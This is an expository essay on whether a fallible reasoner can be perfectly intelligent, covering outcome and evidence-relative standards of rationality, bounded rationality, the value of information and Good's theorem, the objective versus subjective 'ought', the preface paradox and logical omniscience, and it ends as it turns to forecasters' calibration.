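# Can a fallible reasoner be perfectly intelligent? Error, information and the limits of superintelligence

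## What it means for a reasoner to be fallible, infallible or perfectly intelligent

A reasoner is anything that forms beliefs or makes choices based on information, such as a person, a committee or a computer program. It is fallible if it can be wrong. Human beings are fallible, and most philosophers of knowledge hold that no human belief is beyond all possible doubt. Whether a reasoner could be perfectly intelligent and still be fallible depends on what counts as a mistake, and two standards give opposite answers.

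A belief is good by the outcome standard if it is true, and a choice is good if it turns out best, so a perfectly intelligent reasoner would never be wrong. A belief or choice is good by the information-relative standard if it makes the best use of the information the reasoner has. A perfectly intelligent reasoner would then never misuse its information, but it might still be wrong quite often.

A weather forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain for a day that stays dry does badly by the outcome standard, because she gave a high probability to something that did not happen. By the information-relative standard, the dry day is very weak evidence against her. If her data supported 90%, that was the right number to give, and about one in ten such days should stay dry. If it had rained on every one of her 90% days over many years, her numbers would have been too low.

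Russell and Norvig make the same distinction in the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of their textbook on artificial intelligence. Their rational agent picks the action with the highest expected score on a given measure of success, based on its prior knowledge, the actions open to it and everything it has perceived so far. Their example is a man who crosses an empty street in Paris to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that falls off an airliner at 33,000 feet. He made no mistake in crossing. In their terms, rationality maximises expected performance, while perfection maximises actual performance, and nobody could design an agent for perfection in that sense without a way to see the future. An earlier edition, *Artificial Intelligence* (1995), adds that a pedestrian with radar for falling doors would be more successful than this man, but no more rational.

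A reasoner is still at fault for ignorance it could easily have avoided. A pedestrian who steps into a busy road without looking has no evidence that a truck is approaching. Russell and Norvig still count him as irrational, because crossing without looking is too risky given what he knows, and looking first would have improved his prospects.

A perfect record does not prove good reasoning. In *The Ways of Error* (2009), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher imagines someone who must throw the left-hand switch when a light turns green and the right-hand switch when it turns red. He confuses red with green and left with right, so his two errors cancel and he throws the correct switch every time. Rescher separates substantive error, or reaching a wrong result, from procedural error, or using a wrong method. Someone who takes medical advice from a garage mechanic makes a procedural error, even though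 the mechanic may happen to be right. The outcome standard measures substantive error and the information-relative standard measures procedural error. Rescher thinks that whether it is better to be right for bad reasons or wrong for good ones depends on the stakes. But procedure matters more for judging a reasoner than for judging a single result, because a reasoner who was right by luck can't count on being lucky again.

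### Fallible, infallible and omniscient

A reasoner is fallible if it could be wrong, even if it never is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fallibilism*, which traces the term to the nineteenth-century American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, gives the example of a pupil who learned by rote from an unreliable teacher that 2 + 2 = 4. Although that belief could not be false, learning this way could easily have given the pupil a false belief about some other sum, so he holds even this one fallibly.

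Infallibility is the inability to be wrong. Willard-Kyle, in *Against the Doctrine of Infallibility*, defines it for single propositions: a proposition is infallible for someone if that person cannot believe it falsely. By this definition, every truth of mathematics is infallible even for an infant with no mathematical skill, because nobody can falsely believe something that could not have been false. Infallibility about a whole subject is much harder to achieve. Nobody can falsely believe "I exist", but a philosopher who concludes that there are no selves is wrong about whether he exists. In the sense that matters for perfect intelligence, an infallible reasoner cannot be wrong in any belief it forms, either in general or within a stated domain.

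Omniscience is knowledge of every truth. A reasoner whose only belief is that 1 = 1 is never wrong but knows almost nothing. It is infallible if it cannot form any other belief, but fallible if it could, even though it has made no errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Omniscience* also allows for omniscience without infallibility, since one can conceive of a being that knows every truth but could have believed a falsehood. Omniscience implies infallibility only if the being could not have failed to be omniscient.

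Never being wrong is a poor definition of perfect intelligence, because a reasoner that believed only "1 = 1" would satisfy it. Rescher lists the best candidates for error-proof human beliefs: elementary logic, simple arithmetic, definitions, obvious comparisons (orange looks more like red than like blue) and reports of how things seem to oneself. He notes that none of these provides much information about the world. More informative beliefs, such as when Napoleon was born, carry a risk of error.

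### Credences, choices and silence

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability from 0 (complete disbelief) to 1 (complete belief). The forecaster's credence in rain is 0.9 and her credence in a dry day is 0.1.

Credences guide choices through expected value, the average of a choice's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the inconvenience of carrying an umbrella has a value of −1 whatever the weather, and getting soaked has a value of −20. With a credence of 0.9 in rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected value of 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × 0 = −18, and carrying it has an expected value of −1. If the day stays dry, the person who carried the umbrella ends up 1 point behind a neighbour who did not. The neighbour chose better by the outcome standard, but nobody should copy her, because her choice had a much lower expected value.

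A single dry day cannot show whether 90% was the right probability of rain, but a long run of forecasts can help. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a well-calibrated forecaster says 90% on 100 days, it rains on about 90 of them. Good forecasters need calibration, but calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30 days in 100, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is well calibrated, but the forecasts do not help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

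A reasoner who assigns probabilities to its beliefs is still fallible. In an essay for Nautilus, the physicist David Deutsch argues that people who retreat from "I am right" to "I am probably right" are still claiming infallibility, now about the probability, which they can also get wrong. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain when her data support 70% has made a mistake, even if it rains.

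The remaining option is to abstain from answering. Suppose a contestant knows the answers to six of ten true-or-false questions. If she says "I don't know" to the other four, she gets six right and none wrong. If she guesses, she can expect to get eight right and two wrong. Whether she should guess depends on how many points a wrong answer loses. If it loses as many as a right answer gains, she can expect the same score whether she guesses or abstains. Rescher draws the general trade-off as a curve. At one end, a reasoner accepts no falsehoods because it accepts nothing. As it becomes more willing to believe, it accepts more truths and more falsehoods. Better methods would presumably shift the curve, but Rescher thinks no human method can lead someone to believe every truth and no falsehoods. Alan Turing was thinking of a trade-off between error and silence when he remarked in 1947 that a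 machine could not be both infallible and intelligent. A reasoner cannot abstain in the same way when deciding how to act, because doing nothing, such as leaving an umbrella at home, is also a choice.

### Where error comes from

In Rescher's account of ordinary fallibilism, human beings have limited experience of an endlessly complex world, and their needs force them to settle questions before the evidence is complete. He identifies two basic failings, a lack of access to information and incompetence in processing it. Errors are common because a question such as when Napoleon was born has one correct answer and any number of incorrect ones, and because people shape their beliefs to the experience they happen to have, which leads them to generalise where the truth needs qualifications. Some errors are nobody's fault, since a careful reasoner will believe a falsehood when all the available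 evidence points towards it. Rescher reserves natural infallibility for an omniscient God, as distinct from the conventional kind that makes a final court of appeal "infallible" about the law.

This account fits human beings well. For a reasoner with far better senses, memory and computing power, a finer division helps, because some limits give way to improvement and others may not. Five sources of error recur across decision theory, logic, physics and forecasting:

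1. The reasoner lacks facts that bear on the question.
2. There may be chance in the world, so that even a full account of the present leaves the outcome open.
3. The reasoner's computation is limited, so it may have all the facts and still fail to work out what follows from them.
4. Generalising from experience takes assumptions, because any finite record of past cases fits more than one rule for the next case.
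5. Some questions involve the reasoner itself, so that its own belief or choice affects what the right answer is.

The sentence "It is raining, and I do not believe that it is raining" is true of anyone who has not noticed the rain. Yet Willard-Kyle observes that nobody can believe a sentence of this form and be right, because believing it makes it false. He also discusses a friendly demon who makes a coin land whichever way the believer expects, so that she is sure to be right without evidence or skill. If a hostile demon instead made the coin land the other way, every definite prediction she made would be wrong, however intelligent she was. She could avoid error by abstaining, but not by gathering more data about the coin.

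### Bounded rationality

The American social scientist Herbert Simon built a theory on limits of this kind. Economists had long worked with an idealised chooser, economic man, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bounded Rationality*, has complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences and the means to calculate which is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon set out to replace economic man with a chooser who has only the access to information and the computing capacity of real organisms. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he described rationality as bounded when it falls short of omniscience, and named three such shortfalls: the chooser does not know all the alternatives, is uncertain about outside events, and cannot calculate the consequences. Such a chooser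 can satisfice, which means searching until an option meets some level of aspiration and then taking it. A homeowner who receives offers one at a time might settle on $15,000 as acceptable and sell to the first buyer who offers that much, even though a better offer might have come a week later.

Chess isolates the computational limit because both players see the whole board and chance plays no part. Simon estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a game, eight by each side, allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations. He cut the number he examined to fewer than 100 in each of two test positions by looking for clearly won positions and exploring only the lines that might lead to them. However, a winning line may be among those he didn't examine.

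The information-relative standard faces a real difficulty here, because it is unclear whether overlooking that line counts as misusing one's information. The position on the board already settles which moves win, so on a strict reading a player who misses a win has failed to use the information she has. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, define perfect rationality in this strict way, as acting at every instant to maximise expected utility (expected value, with results scored by how much the agent wants them) given the information acquired so far. They point out that no such agent exists outside trivial environments, because choosing requires computation, which takes time. A chess program might be certain to find the right move but take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. They propose bounded optimality instead, by which an agent is as good as it can be if it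 runs the best program that its computing resources allow.

Formal definitions of intelligence such as AIXI, a mathematical agent with unlimited computation, still use the strict reading. On the lenient reading, a perfectly intelligent reasoner could lose at chess, or fail to see a consequence of facts it already holds, without any fault in its design. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, leans towards the lenient reading for today's AI agents and suggests that a decision may need to be judged by the information, time and resources the agent had when making it. Foster adds that such an agent continually decides how much computation, money and human attention to use in making decisions. Stopping too early, or thinking too long about something trivial, can therefore be a mistake even on the lenient reading.

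## A doctor choosing between drugs without complete information

In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson described a doctor who chooses well although she knows that a different choice would turn out better. Jill's patient, John, has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. She can give him one of three drugs. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint but will not cure it. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill John, but Jill cannot tell which is which. She should give drug A, because a 50% chance of curing a minor complaint does not justify a 50% chance of killing the patient.

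A doctor with complete information would never give drug A, because she would know which of the other two was the cure. Jill knows this, so by the outcome standard she makes a mistake knowingly when she gives A, unlike the pedestrian in Paris, who had no idea that a door was falling towards him. Trying to avoid the mistake by giving B or C would be far worse. As Kiesewetter (2011) points out in *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent*, following Jackson, a doctor who does whatever is most likely to turn out best will not give drug A, because B and C each have a 50% chance of being the best drug and A has no chance. Greater intelligence alone would not help Jill, since nothing she knows favours B over C.

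### What the missing fact is worth

Suppose a cure is worth 100, relief 80 and death −1,000, and drug A is certain to bring relief. Drug A then has an expected value of 80, while B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −450. Even if the wrong drug did nothing (a value of 0), B and C would each have an expected value of only 50, so Jill should still give drug A.

If Jill knew for certain which drug was the cure, she would give it to John, and he would get 100 instead of 80. The value of this information, meaning the rise in the expected value of her best choice, is therefore 20. It is only 20, even though the information distinguishes a cure from a poison, because without it Jill would give John drug A, which relieves his condition without putting him in danger.

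Less reliable information may be worth nothing. Suppose a laboratory test identifies the cure correctly 90% of the time, whichever drug it is. If Jill gives the drug that the test indicates, the expected value is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−1,000) = −10. She would do better to give drug A whatever the result, so she has no use for the test. If the test has reliability *r*, acting on it yields

100*r* − 1,000(1 − *r*) = 1,100*r* − 1,000,

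which is more than 80 only if *r* is above 1,080/1,100, or about 98.2%. A 95% test yields 45 and is also worthless to her. A 99% test yields 89 and is worth 9.

The 90% test gives Jill a good deal of evidence, raising her credence that one of the drugs is the cure from 50% to 90%, but it has no value because it cannot change what she does. Two such tests might change her choice. Suppose their errors are independent, and Jill gives the drug they indicate if they agree and drug A if they don't. Both tests indicate the cure 81% of the time, both indicate the poison 1% of the time, and they disagree the other 18%. The expected value is 0.81 × 100 + 0.01 × (−1,000) + 0.18 × 80 = 85.4. Giving drug A without testing has a value of 80, so the two tests together are worth 5.4.

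### Good's theorem

The 90% test did not help Jill, but it did not harm her either, because she could ignore it. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved a general theorem to this effect. Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. Good replied that the better-informed bettor can expect to do at least as well. Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson (1931) and the statistician L. J. Savage (1954) also came before Good.

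The theorem concerns an agent who maximises expected value and updates by Bayes' rule, which makes the new credence in a hypothesis proportional to the old credence times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Suppose this agent can observe the result of an experiment before choosing, without giving up money, time or anything else of value. Then the expected value of observing first and then choosing is at least as high as that of choosing now.

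In Jill's 99% test, for example, each result has a probability of 0.5, so each entry under a result is 0.5 multiplied by the drug's expected value given that result.

| Drug | Test indicates B | Test indicates C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| B | 44.5 | −494.5 | −450 |
| C | −494.5 | 44.5 | −450 |

Without the test, Jill has to choose a whole row, and the best row totals 80. The test lets her choose the best entry in each column, for a total of 44.5 + 44.5 = 89. Choosing column by column can never be worse, because she can still choose the same row in every column. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) uses the same comparison of rows and columns to show that perfect information never lowers expected utility.

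The general proof follows the same steps. Let *f*(*a*, *e*) be the probability of result *e* multiplied by the expected value of act *a* given *e*. For any act, these entries add up to its expected value now. Let *a*\* be the act that is best now. For each result, the best available entry is at least as large as the entry for *a*\*:

max<sub>*a*</sub> *f*(*a*, *e*) ≥ *f*(*a*\*, *e*).

Adding these inequalities over all the results gives

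Σ<sub>*e*</sub> max<sub>*a*</sub> *f*(*a*, *e*) ≥ Σ<sub>*e*</sub> *f*(*a*\*, *e*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> Σ<sub>*e*</sub> *f*(*a*, *e*).

The left side is the expected value of observing and then choosing, and the right side is the expected value of choosing now. The left side is strictly larger if at least one possible result would make another act better than *a*\*. The 90% test has no such result, because drug A has the higher expected value whichever result comes back.

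*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) restates the theorem as the principle that a Bayesian agent trusts a more informed version of itself. Jill should be happy to hand the decision to a doctor who shares her aims and has all her evidence plus the test result.

### When more information does not help

Good's theorem covers only free information. If the 99% test is painful, or if waiting for the result makes John's skin worse, and these harms come to more than 9 points, Jill should give drug A straight away. Good extended his argument to evidence a person already has by treating a look through one's own records as another observation. Looking through them is worthwhile if it takes negligible time and effort, but it may not be for a reasoner short of time or computing power.

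The agent must also update correctly. Suppose Jill believes that the 90% reliable test is 99% reliable. She will give the drug it indicates and expect a value of 89, when the true expected value is −10. She will think the free test raised her expected value by 9 points, when it actually lowered it by 90. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) points out that, for agents who do not follow Bayes' rule, one could measure the value of information using either the credences they have or the ones they should have.

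The theorem still holds for people with ordinary risk aversion. Someone who especially dislikes large losses can give them very low values, as Jill does with death, and still maximise expected value. But the theorem fails under some more cautious decision rules. Suppose Ann can bet on a fair coin that has already landed out of sight. She wins 100 if it landed heads and loses 50 if it landed tails, so the bet's expected value is 25. A second coin has also landed, and Ann has no idea how biased it is, so its probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. Instead of settling on a single probability, she judges every option by its lowest expected value across that range.

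A friend now tells her, for free, that the two coins match. The first coin shows heads exactly when the second does, so Ann's probability for the first coin now also ranges from 0 to 1. The lowest expected value of the bet is now −50, so she turns it down. She would also turn it down if the friend said the coins did not match. Either answer reduces the value of her position from 25 to 0, so she would have paid to avoid hearing it.

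*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs like Ann's, under the plausible decision theories for such agents. Ann would lose nothing if she could bind herself in advance to take the bet whatever her friend said. That policy looks best beforehand, but she no longer wants to follow it once she has heard her friend. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) similarly proves that, for a cautious rule, free information cannot have negative value if policies of ignoring it remain available, but it can if the agent has to act on it.

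Free information can also do harm when other people react to it. Suppose a used car is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one is worth $9,000 to its owner and $10,000 to a buyer, and a bad one is worth $1,000 to the owner and $2,000 to the buyer. If neither knows which it is, they can trade at $5,500 and each expect to gain $500. Now a mechanic offers to inspect the car and tell only the owner, and the buyer knows this. The owner will not sell a good car for less than $9,000, and the buyer will not pay that much for a car worth $6,000 to her on average. The owner can therefore sell only a bad car, for perhaps $1,500, and his expected gain falls to $250. He would do better to refuse the inspection openly. The example violates a condition listed in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), that the agent's acts must not alter the probabilities of the states of the world. The same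 problem arises in games with hidden information.

Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem is about average outcomes, so John can still end up worse off. If Jill acts on the 99% test, he has a 99% chance of gaining 20, by getting a cure instead of relief, and a 1% chance of losing 1,080, by dying instead of getting relief. The average gain is 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 1,080 = 9. If he dies, he would have lived had Jill never ordered the test, but she was still right to order it and act on it.

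Accurate evidence can mislead. In an example of Hosiasson's that Torsell quotes, someone draws a card from a full pack and lays it face down. The probability that it is a face card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13, or about 23%. An observer then notices a mark on the back. Only one in five of the marked cards is a face card, so the probability falls to 20%. If the card is a king, a true observation has moved her credence away from the truth. She could not have avoided this by ignoring misleading evidence, because she would have had to know the card to recognise the evidence as misleading.

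### What the doctor ought to do

Philosophers disagree about whether Jill ought to give drug A. Objectivists, such as G. E. Moore, hold that what people ought to do depends on all the facts, including those they don't know, so Jill ought to give whichever of B and C is the cure. Perspectivists hold that it depends on the agent's perspective, which most of them now take to be the evidence available to her, so Jill ought to give A. According to Zimmerman, W. D. Ross proposed the objective view in *The Right and the Good* and gave it up for a subjective one in *Foundations of Ethics*.

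Another well-known case has the same structure, with lives at stake whatever the agent does. Donald Regan described an early version in 1980, and Parfit credits him in *What We Together Do* (1988). Floodwater is rising in a mine, and ten miners are together in one of two shafts, each equally likely. The rescuers must close one of three floodgates before they can find out which shaft the miners are in.

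| Gate closed | Miners in shaft A | Miners in shaft B | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 1 | 10 saved | none saved | 5 |
| Gate 2 | none saved | 10 saved | 5 |
| Gate 3 | 9 saved | 9 saved | 9 |

They ought to close gate 3, although they know that another gate would save one more life. Parfit calls this act subjectively right but objectively wrong. He thinks objective rightness is a moral theory's ideal but has little practical importance, because nobody can aim at the truth rather than at what they have reason to believe.

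The miners case also raises a logical puzzle. It seems true that if the miners are in shaft A, the rescuers ought to close gate 1, and that if they are in shaft B, the rescuers ought to close gate 2. The miners are in one shaft or the other, so it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to close gate 1 or ought to close gate 2. This contradicts the verdict that they ought to close gate 3. Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane reject modus ponens, the rule that lets one infer Q from P and "if P, then Q". Andrić, in *The Case of the Miners*, less drastically rejects the two conditionals, at least on the reading that produces the contradiction. Where the miners are does not change what the rescuers ought to do while they have no evidence of it.

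Kiesewetter objects that objectivism cannot guide Jill. She cannot follow the instruction to give the cure because she does not know which drug it is, but she does know that it is not drug A. If she accepts objectivism, she must therefore believe that she ought not to give drug A, and on a widely held view a rational person intends to act in line with such beliefs. She would then have to run a 50% risk of killing John to avoid leaving him with a mild complaint.

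Objectivists usually reply that a person can do wrong without being to blame, and can be to blame without doing wrong. Graham's *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* gives the example of someone who leaves a cloakroom with another person's jacket, which looks exactly like his own. On the objectivist's account, he violates the owner's right to the jacket, but nobody should blame him if he could not have known. In another case, Chen can help someone find her wallet by switching on a light, but unknown to Chen, the switch will set off a bomb that kills twenty people. An objectivist can say that flipping the switch would be wrong, but that Chen would be to blame for not flipping it, since all her evidence indicates that it will only do good. By the same reasoning, Jill would be to blame for giving John drug B, even if B is what she ought to give.

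This explains how to judge Jill afterwards, but she still needs some way to decide. Graham replies that critics who demand guidance rarely say what would make a moral theory usable, or who should be able to use it. An objectivist could add that wrongs differ in seriousness. Giving drug A is a small wrong and killing John is an enormous one, so a doctor who wants to avoid serious wrongs has good reason to give drug A. This gets the right answer, but it does so by weighing possible wrongs by their probability on Jill's evidence, which is very close to what a perspectivist would have told her to do. Perspectivists should not claim too much for expected value either. Fred Feldman argues that utilitarians cannot make their theory practical by switching to expected utility. Jill has only three drugs and two possibilities to consider, but many real decisions involve far more of both.

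The way people talk about such cases afterwards gives some support to each side. Spelman (2017), in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*, imagines Jill learning later that B was the cure. She might well say, "I should have prescribed drug B," but she would not say that she had violated a moral obligation by prescribing A. Spelman concludes that "should" has an objective sense that "moral obligation" lacks.

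The strongest support for objectivism comes from how people give and seek advice. Suppose a colleague who knows that C is the cure tells Jill that she ought to give C. This sounds true, and it seems to answer Jill's question. She might even reply that she was wrong to think she ought to give A, although A was the drug to give on the evidence she had before her colleague spoke. Advisers, and people who look for more evidence before deciding, seem to be trying to identify the objectively best act.

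Kiesewetter answers that what Jill ought to do depends on the evidence she will have when she acts. By then she will have heard her colleague's advice, so the advice is true, partly because he gave it. If she can't hear him, or has good grounds to distrust him, she ought to give drug A, because anything else would be too risky. If her distrust is unreasonable, she ought to give C, because she would believe him if she were reasoning properly.

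If what Jill ought to do tomorrow depends on whatever evidence she has by then, she could settle the question as well by staying ignorant, or even by destroying evidence, as by looking for more. Kiesewetter therefore makes it depend on the evidence she would have if she looked for it as she ought to. Suppose she has good reason to search the medical journals tonight, and the search would show that C is the cure. Then it is true tonight that she ought to give C tomorrow. If she goes to bed instead, and in the morning it is too late to search, she ought to give A. But suppose the journals contain nothing useful, and a former colleague whom she had no reason to call has just discovered the answer. Then it is true all along that she ought to give A, although a phone call would have led to a cure.

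This still does not explain why Jill's colleague helps her by sharing what he knows, because she could have correctly concluded without him that she ought to give A. Kiesewetter accepts this and says that the colleague helps her with something else. She wants John to get well, and better information puts her in a better position to help him. In the numerical version of the case, the colleague's information raises the value of her choice from 80 to 100, whichever account of "ought" is correct. Kiesewetter compares this with belief. Someone who knows that a fair coin has landed, but not how, should believe neither that it landed heads nor that it landed tails, although one of those beliefs would be true. She withholds belief because she cares about the truth, just as Jill gives the second-best drug because she cares about John.

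Some philosophers accept both kinds of "ought". In the blog post *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), the objective "ought" picks out the decision an ideal observer would advise, as the outcome standard does, and the subjective or rational "ought" picks out the wisest decision on the available evidence, as the information-relative standard does. Graham and Kiesewetter both resist this division because a person deciding what to do asks a single question and needs a single answer. But the division works for judging how well someone reasons, and Jill reasons well even though she knows the drug she gives John isn't the best one.

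## An author who expects mistakes in her own book

Jill knows that the drug she gives John is not the best one. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes a similar predicament for beliefs. An author has checked every claim in her new book and believes each of them. But she also believed the claims in her earlier books, and readers found mistakes in those, so she writes in the preface that this book contains mistakes too. Makinson found such an admission in a real textbook, R. L. Wilder's *Introduction to the Foundations of Mathematics* (1952). He thought it was rational for an author to learn from experience in this way, yet her beliefs cannot all be true.

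She says that her book does contain mistakes, which is a stronger claim than saying that she could be wrong. Someone who says "I believe there is a train at 10:15, but I could be wrong" may well be right about the train. Makinson treats that remark as a separate puzzle because it admits only the possibility of error.

### Inconsistent beliefs, coherent credences

Suppose the book makes 300 claims, and the author believes each one. In the preface she adds a 301st belief, that at least one of the 300 is false. If all 300 claims are true, the 301st belief is false; otherwise, at least one of the claims is false. Either way she has a false belief, and she can work this out without checking any facts. Her beliefs are inconsistent, meaning that they could not all be true.

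If she has a credence of 0.99 in each of the 300 claims and the claims are independent, her credence that the whole book is correct should be 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.049. Her credence in the preface's statement that the book contains at least one mistake should therefore be about 0.95. She should expect 300 × 0.01 = 3 errors on average.

These credences are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability, because a single assignment of probabilities yields all 301 of them. The assignment gives each possible pattern of true and false claims a probability, found by multiplying together 0.99 for every true claim and 0.01 for every false one. These probabilities add up to 1. The patterns in which *s*<sub>1</sub> is true have a total probability of 0.99, and the same goes for each of the other claims. Only one pattern has no errors, and its probability is 0.049, so the patterns with at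 least one error have a total probability of 0.951.

The 95% figure holds only if the errors are independent. If all the claims came from one source and were either all true or all false, the chance of any error would be only 1%, although the expected number of errors would still be 3.

By the outcome standard, the author has a reason to leave out the preface, since doing so would raise her chance of holding no false beliefs about her book from zero to 5%. But she would be giving up a belief that is 95% likely to be true. If the book had 500 such claims, the preface would be 99.3% likely to be true, and she would be more confident in it than in any single claim in the book.

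### Ways out of the paradox

Makinson tentatively answers that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the whole collection is not. He concedes that this answer may be unwelcome, because she would have to change her beliefs to make the collection rational, yet she has good grounds for every one.

Many philosophers instead give up the rule that anyone who may rationally believe each of two things may also believe that both are true. At a credence of 0.99 each, two independent claims have a 98% probability of both being true, but for 69 such claims the probability that all are true is just below half. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, calls the rule unreliable for uncertain inference. Without it, the author can believe each claim and the preface without having to believe a contradiction. However, she can no longer rely on an argument just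 because she believes each premise. That seems right for an argument with 300 uncertain premises, but people also routinely combine two or three beliefs without hesitation.

Another response is to take credences as basic and treat "she believes it" as a rough way of saying that her credence is high. The inconsistency is then like a rounding error, since rounding each 0.99 up to 1 gives 300 true claims when the expected number is 297. One can also deny that the author fully believes each claim, because full belief would leave no room for the doubt in her preface. But then she would fully believe very little, since hardly any claim about the world is beyond doubt, and her flat assertions in the book would be odd.

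These last two responses differ mainly over whether a credence of 0.99 counts as belief. We can judge how well the author reasons from her credences alone. A perfect reasoner with the same evidence would have the same credences and also expect three errors, so the preface is not a sign of bad reasoning.

### Certainty about logic

This defence works for a book of history, but Wilder's book was about mathematics. The rules of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1, so a coherent reasoner is certain of every theorem of logic, however long its proof. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. If the author's 300 claims are theorems of logic, a credence of 0.99 in each is incoherent. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz concludes that an ideally rational agent would never need to extend her knowledge by reasoning, because she would already know everything that followed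 from what she knew.

It is not obvious that rationality should demand this. Daniel Garber, whom Titelbaum quotes in *Rationality's Fixed Point*, thought that not knowing the smallest prime above one million was no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. Titelbaum replies that a theory of rationality that drops the requirement entirely can no longer require consistency. A reasoner who is allowed to doubt that "all humans are mortal" implies "Socrates is mortal" is also allowed to be more confident that all humans are mortal than that Socrates is. Theories can still relax the requirement, and *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) develops a Bayesian theory that permits logical ignorance.

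Christensen (2007) argues in *Does Murphy’s Law Apply in Epistemology?* that certainty about logic can be irrational even for someone capable of it. Suppose a woman proves a theorem T and checks the proof several times. Let M be the claim that her belief in T is false and results from a mistake in her thinking. If M is true, T is false, so her credence that T is false must be at least as high as her credence in M. She has made mistakes balancing her checkbook, so she should give M some credence, however small. Her credence in T should therefore be less than 1, and she should not bet her house against a nickel that T is true.

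She might object that her proof of T is also a proof that M is false. Suppose a trusted colleague tells her that a friend has been putting a drug in people's coffee. The drug causes reasoning errors in 99% of those who take it, and they notice nothing except sweaty palms. Her palms are sweaty. Even if she belongs to the immune 1% and her proof is perfect, she would be irrational to ignore this news. Christensen thinks the objection fails for milder doubts too, because it would equally justify ignoring the news about the drug.

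An ideal reasoner never makes mistakes in logic, but Christensen doubts that she could be certain of this. Even if she has never made a mistake, she could make her first today, and she would be unable to notice some kinds of impairment in herself. She also can't use her own theorems as evidence that she is reliable. If she became certain of 10,000 of them, she could conclude that she had made no mistakes in proving them, but this would be like testing a fuel gauge against its own reading.

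Christensen therefore finds that three ideals conflict: beliefs should respect logic, fit the evidence, and reflect what the reasoner thinks of her own reliability. If she is certain of T, she ignores the possibility that she has made a mistake, but if she is less than certain, she falls short of logic. The possibility of error guarantees an imperfection, which is why his title refers to Murphy's Law, that whatever can go wrong will. He still counts coherence as an ideal, to be balanced against the others as scientists balance simplicity against fit with the data. An omniscient being might satisfy all three ideals, because she would have no need to doubt herself. For anyone with limited information, "ideally rational" can mean either having the best beliefs possible on the evidence or satisfying every ideal at once, which may be impossible.

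### Replies to Christensen

Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, defends certainty about logic by distinguishing having justification for a belief from holding it in a justified way. In his view, someone who guesses that a complicated theorem is true has full justification to believe it, because the justification comes from the logical truth itself. But she doesn't hold the belief in a justified way, since the same guesswork could have led her to a falsehood. Likewise, learning about the drug doesn't remove an ordinary person's justification for T, but it stops her from being certain of T in a justified way. If she tended to dismiss such warnings, she would dismiss them after a bad proof as readily as after a good one. An ideal reasoner never mistakes a falsehood for a theorem, so she can use her proof to rule out M.

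Smithies accepts the odd consequence that an ideal reasoner with strong but misleading evidence that she has taken the drug should remain certain of T, while perhaps concluding that she reached it by a faulty route, like Rescher's switch operator, whose two errors cancelled out. It is hard to believe that a faulty route led to the truth for one theorem, and much harder for 10,000. The two philosophers give ordinary people much the same advice, since Smithies agrees that, by ordinary standards, they should become less confident of T when they hear about the drug.

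Titelbaum starts from akrasia, which here means holding a belief while also believing that rationality forbids it. Most philosophers think this is irrational. Suppose someone's situation requires her to believe T but also permits her to believe that rationality forbids believing T. If she has both beliefs, she is akratic. If she gives up T, she lacks a belief that her situation requires. So her situation cannot permit the belief that rationality forbids T, however much testimony supports it. Titelbaum generalises this into the Fixed Point Thesis, that mistakes about what rationality requires are failures of rationality.

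In Titelbaum's hardest case, Greg does a calculation correctly and a thousand mathematical experts then tell him he got it wrong. The Fixed Point Thesis implies that Greg should keep his answer. Titelbaum admits that this feels preposterous, but he trusts the principle against akrasia more than the intuition about Greg. He suggests to those who cannot give up either that Greg may be in a dilemma with no flawless option, which is close to Christensen's conclusion. Christensen has since questioned the principle against akrasia in *Akratic (Epistemic) Modesty*. Bradley (2025) argues in *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism* that words such as "ought" refer to different things in different contexts, so which answer about what someone ought to believe is true also depends on the context.

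If Smithies is right, a perfectly logical reasoner can doubt herself, because even he does not require an ideal reasoner to be certain that she reasons perfectly. But a coherent reasoner must be certain of the answer to one question about her own performance.

### Forecasters who are certain of their own calibration

The author expects three errors in her 300 claims, as calibration requires if she is 99% confident in each. In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved the stronger result that a Bayesian forecaster, who starts with coherent credences about every possible sequence of outcomes and updates by Bayes' rule, is certain that she will be calibrated in the long run.

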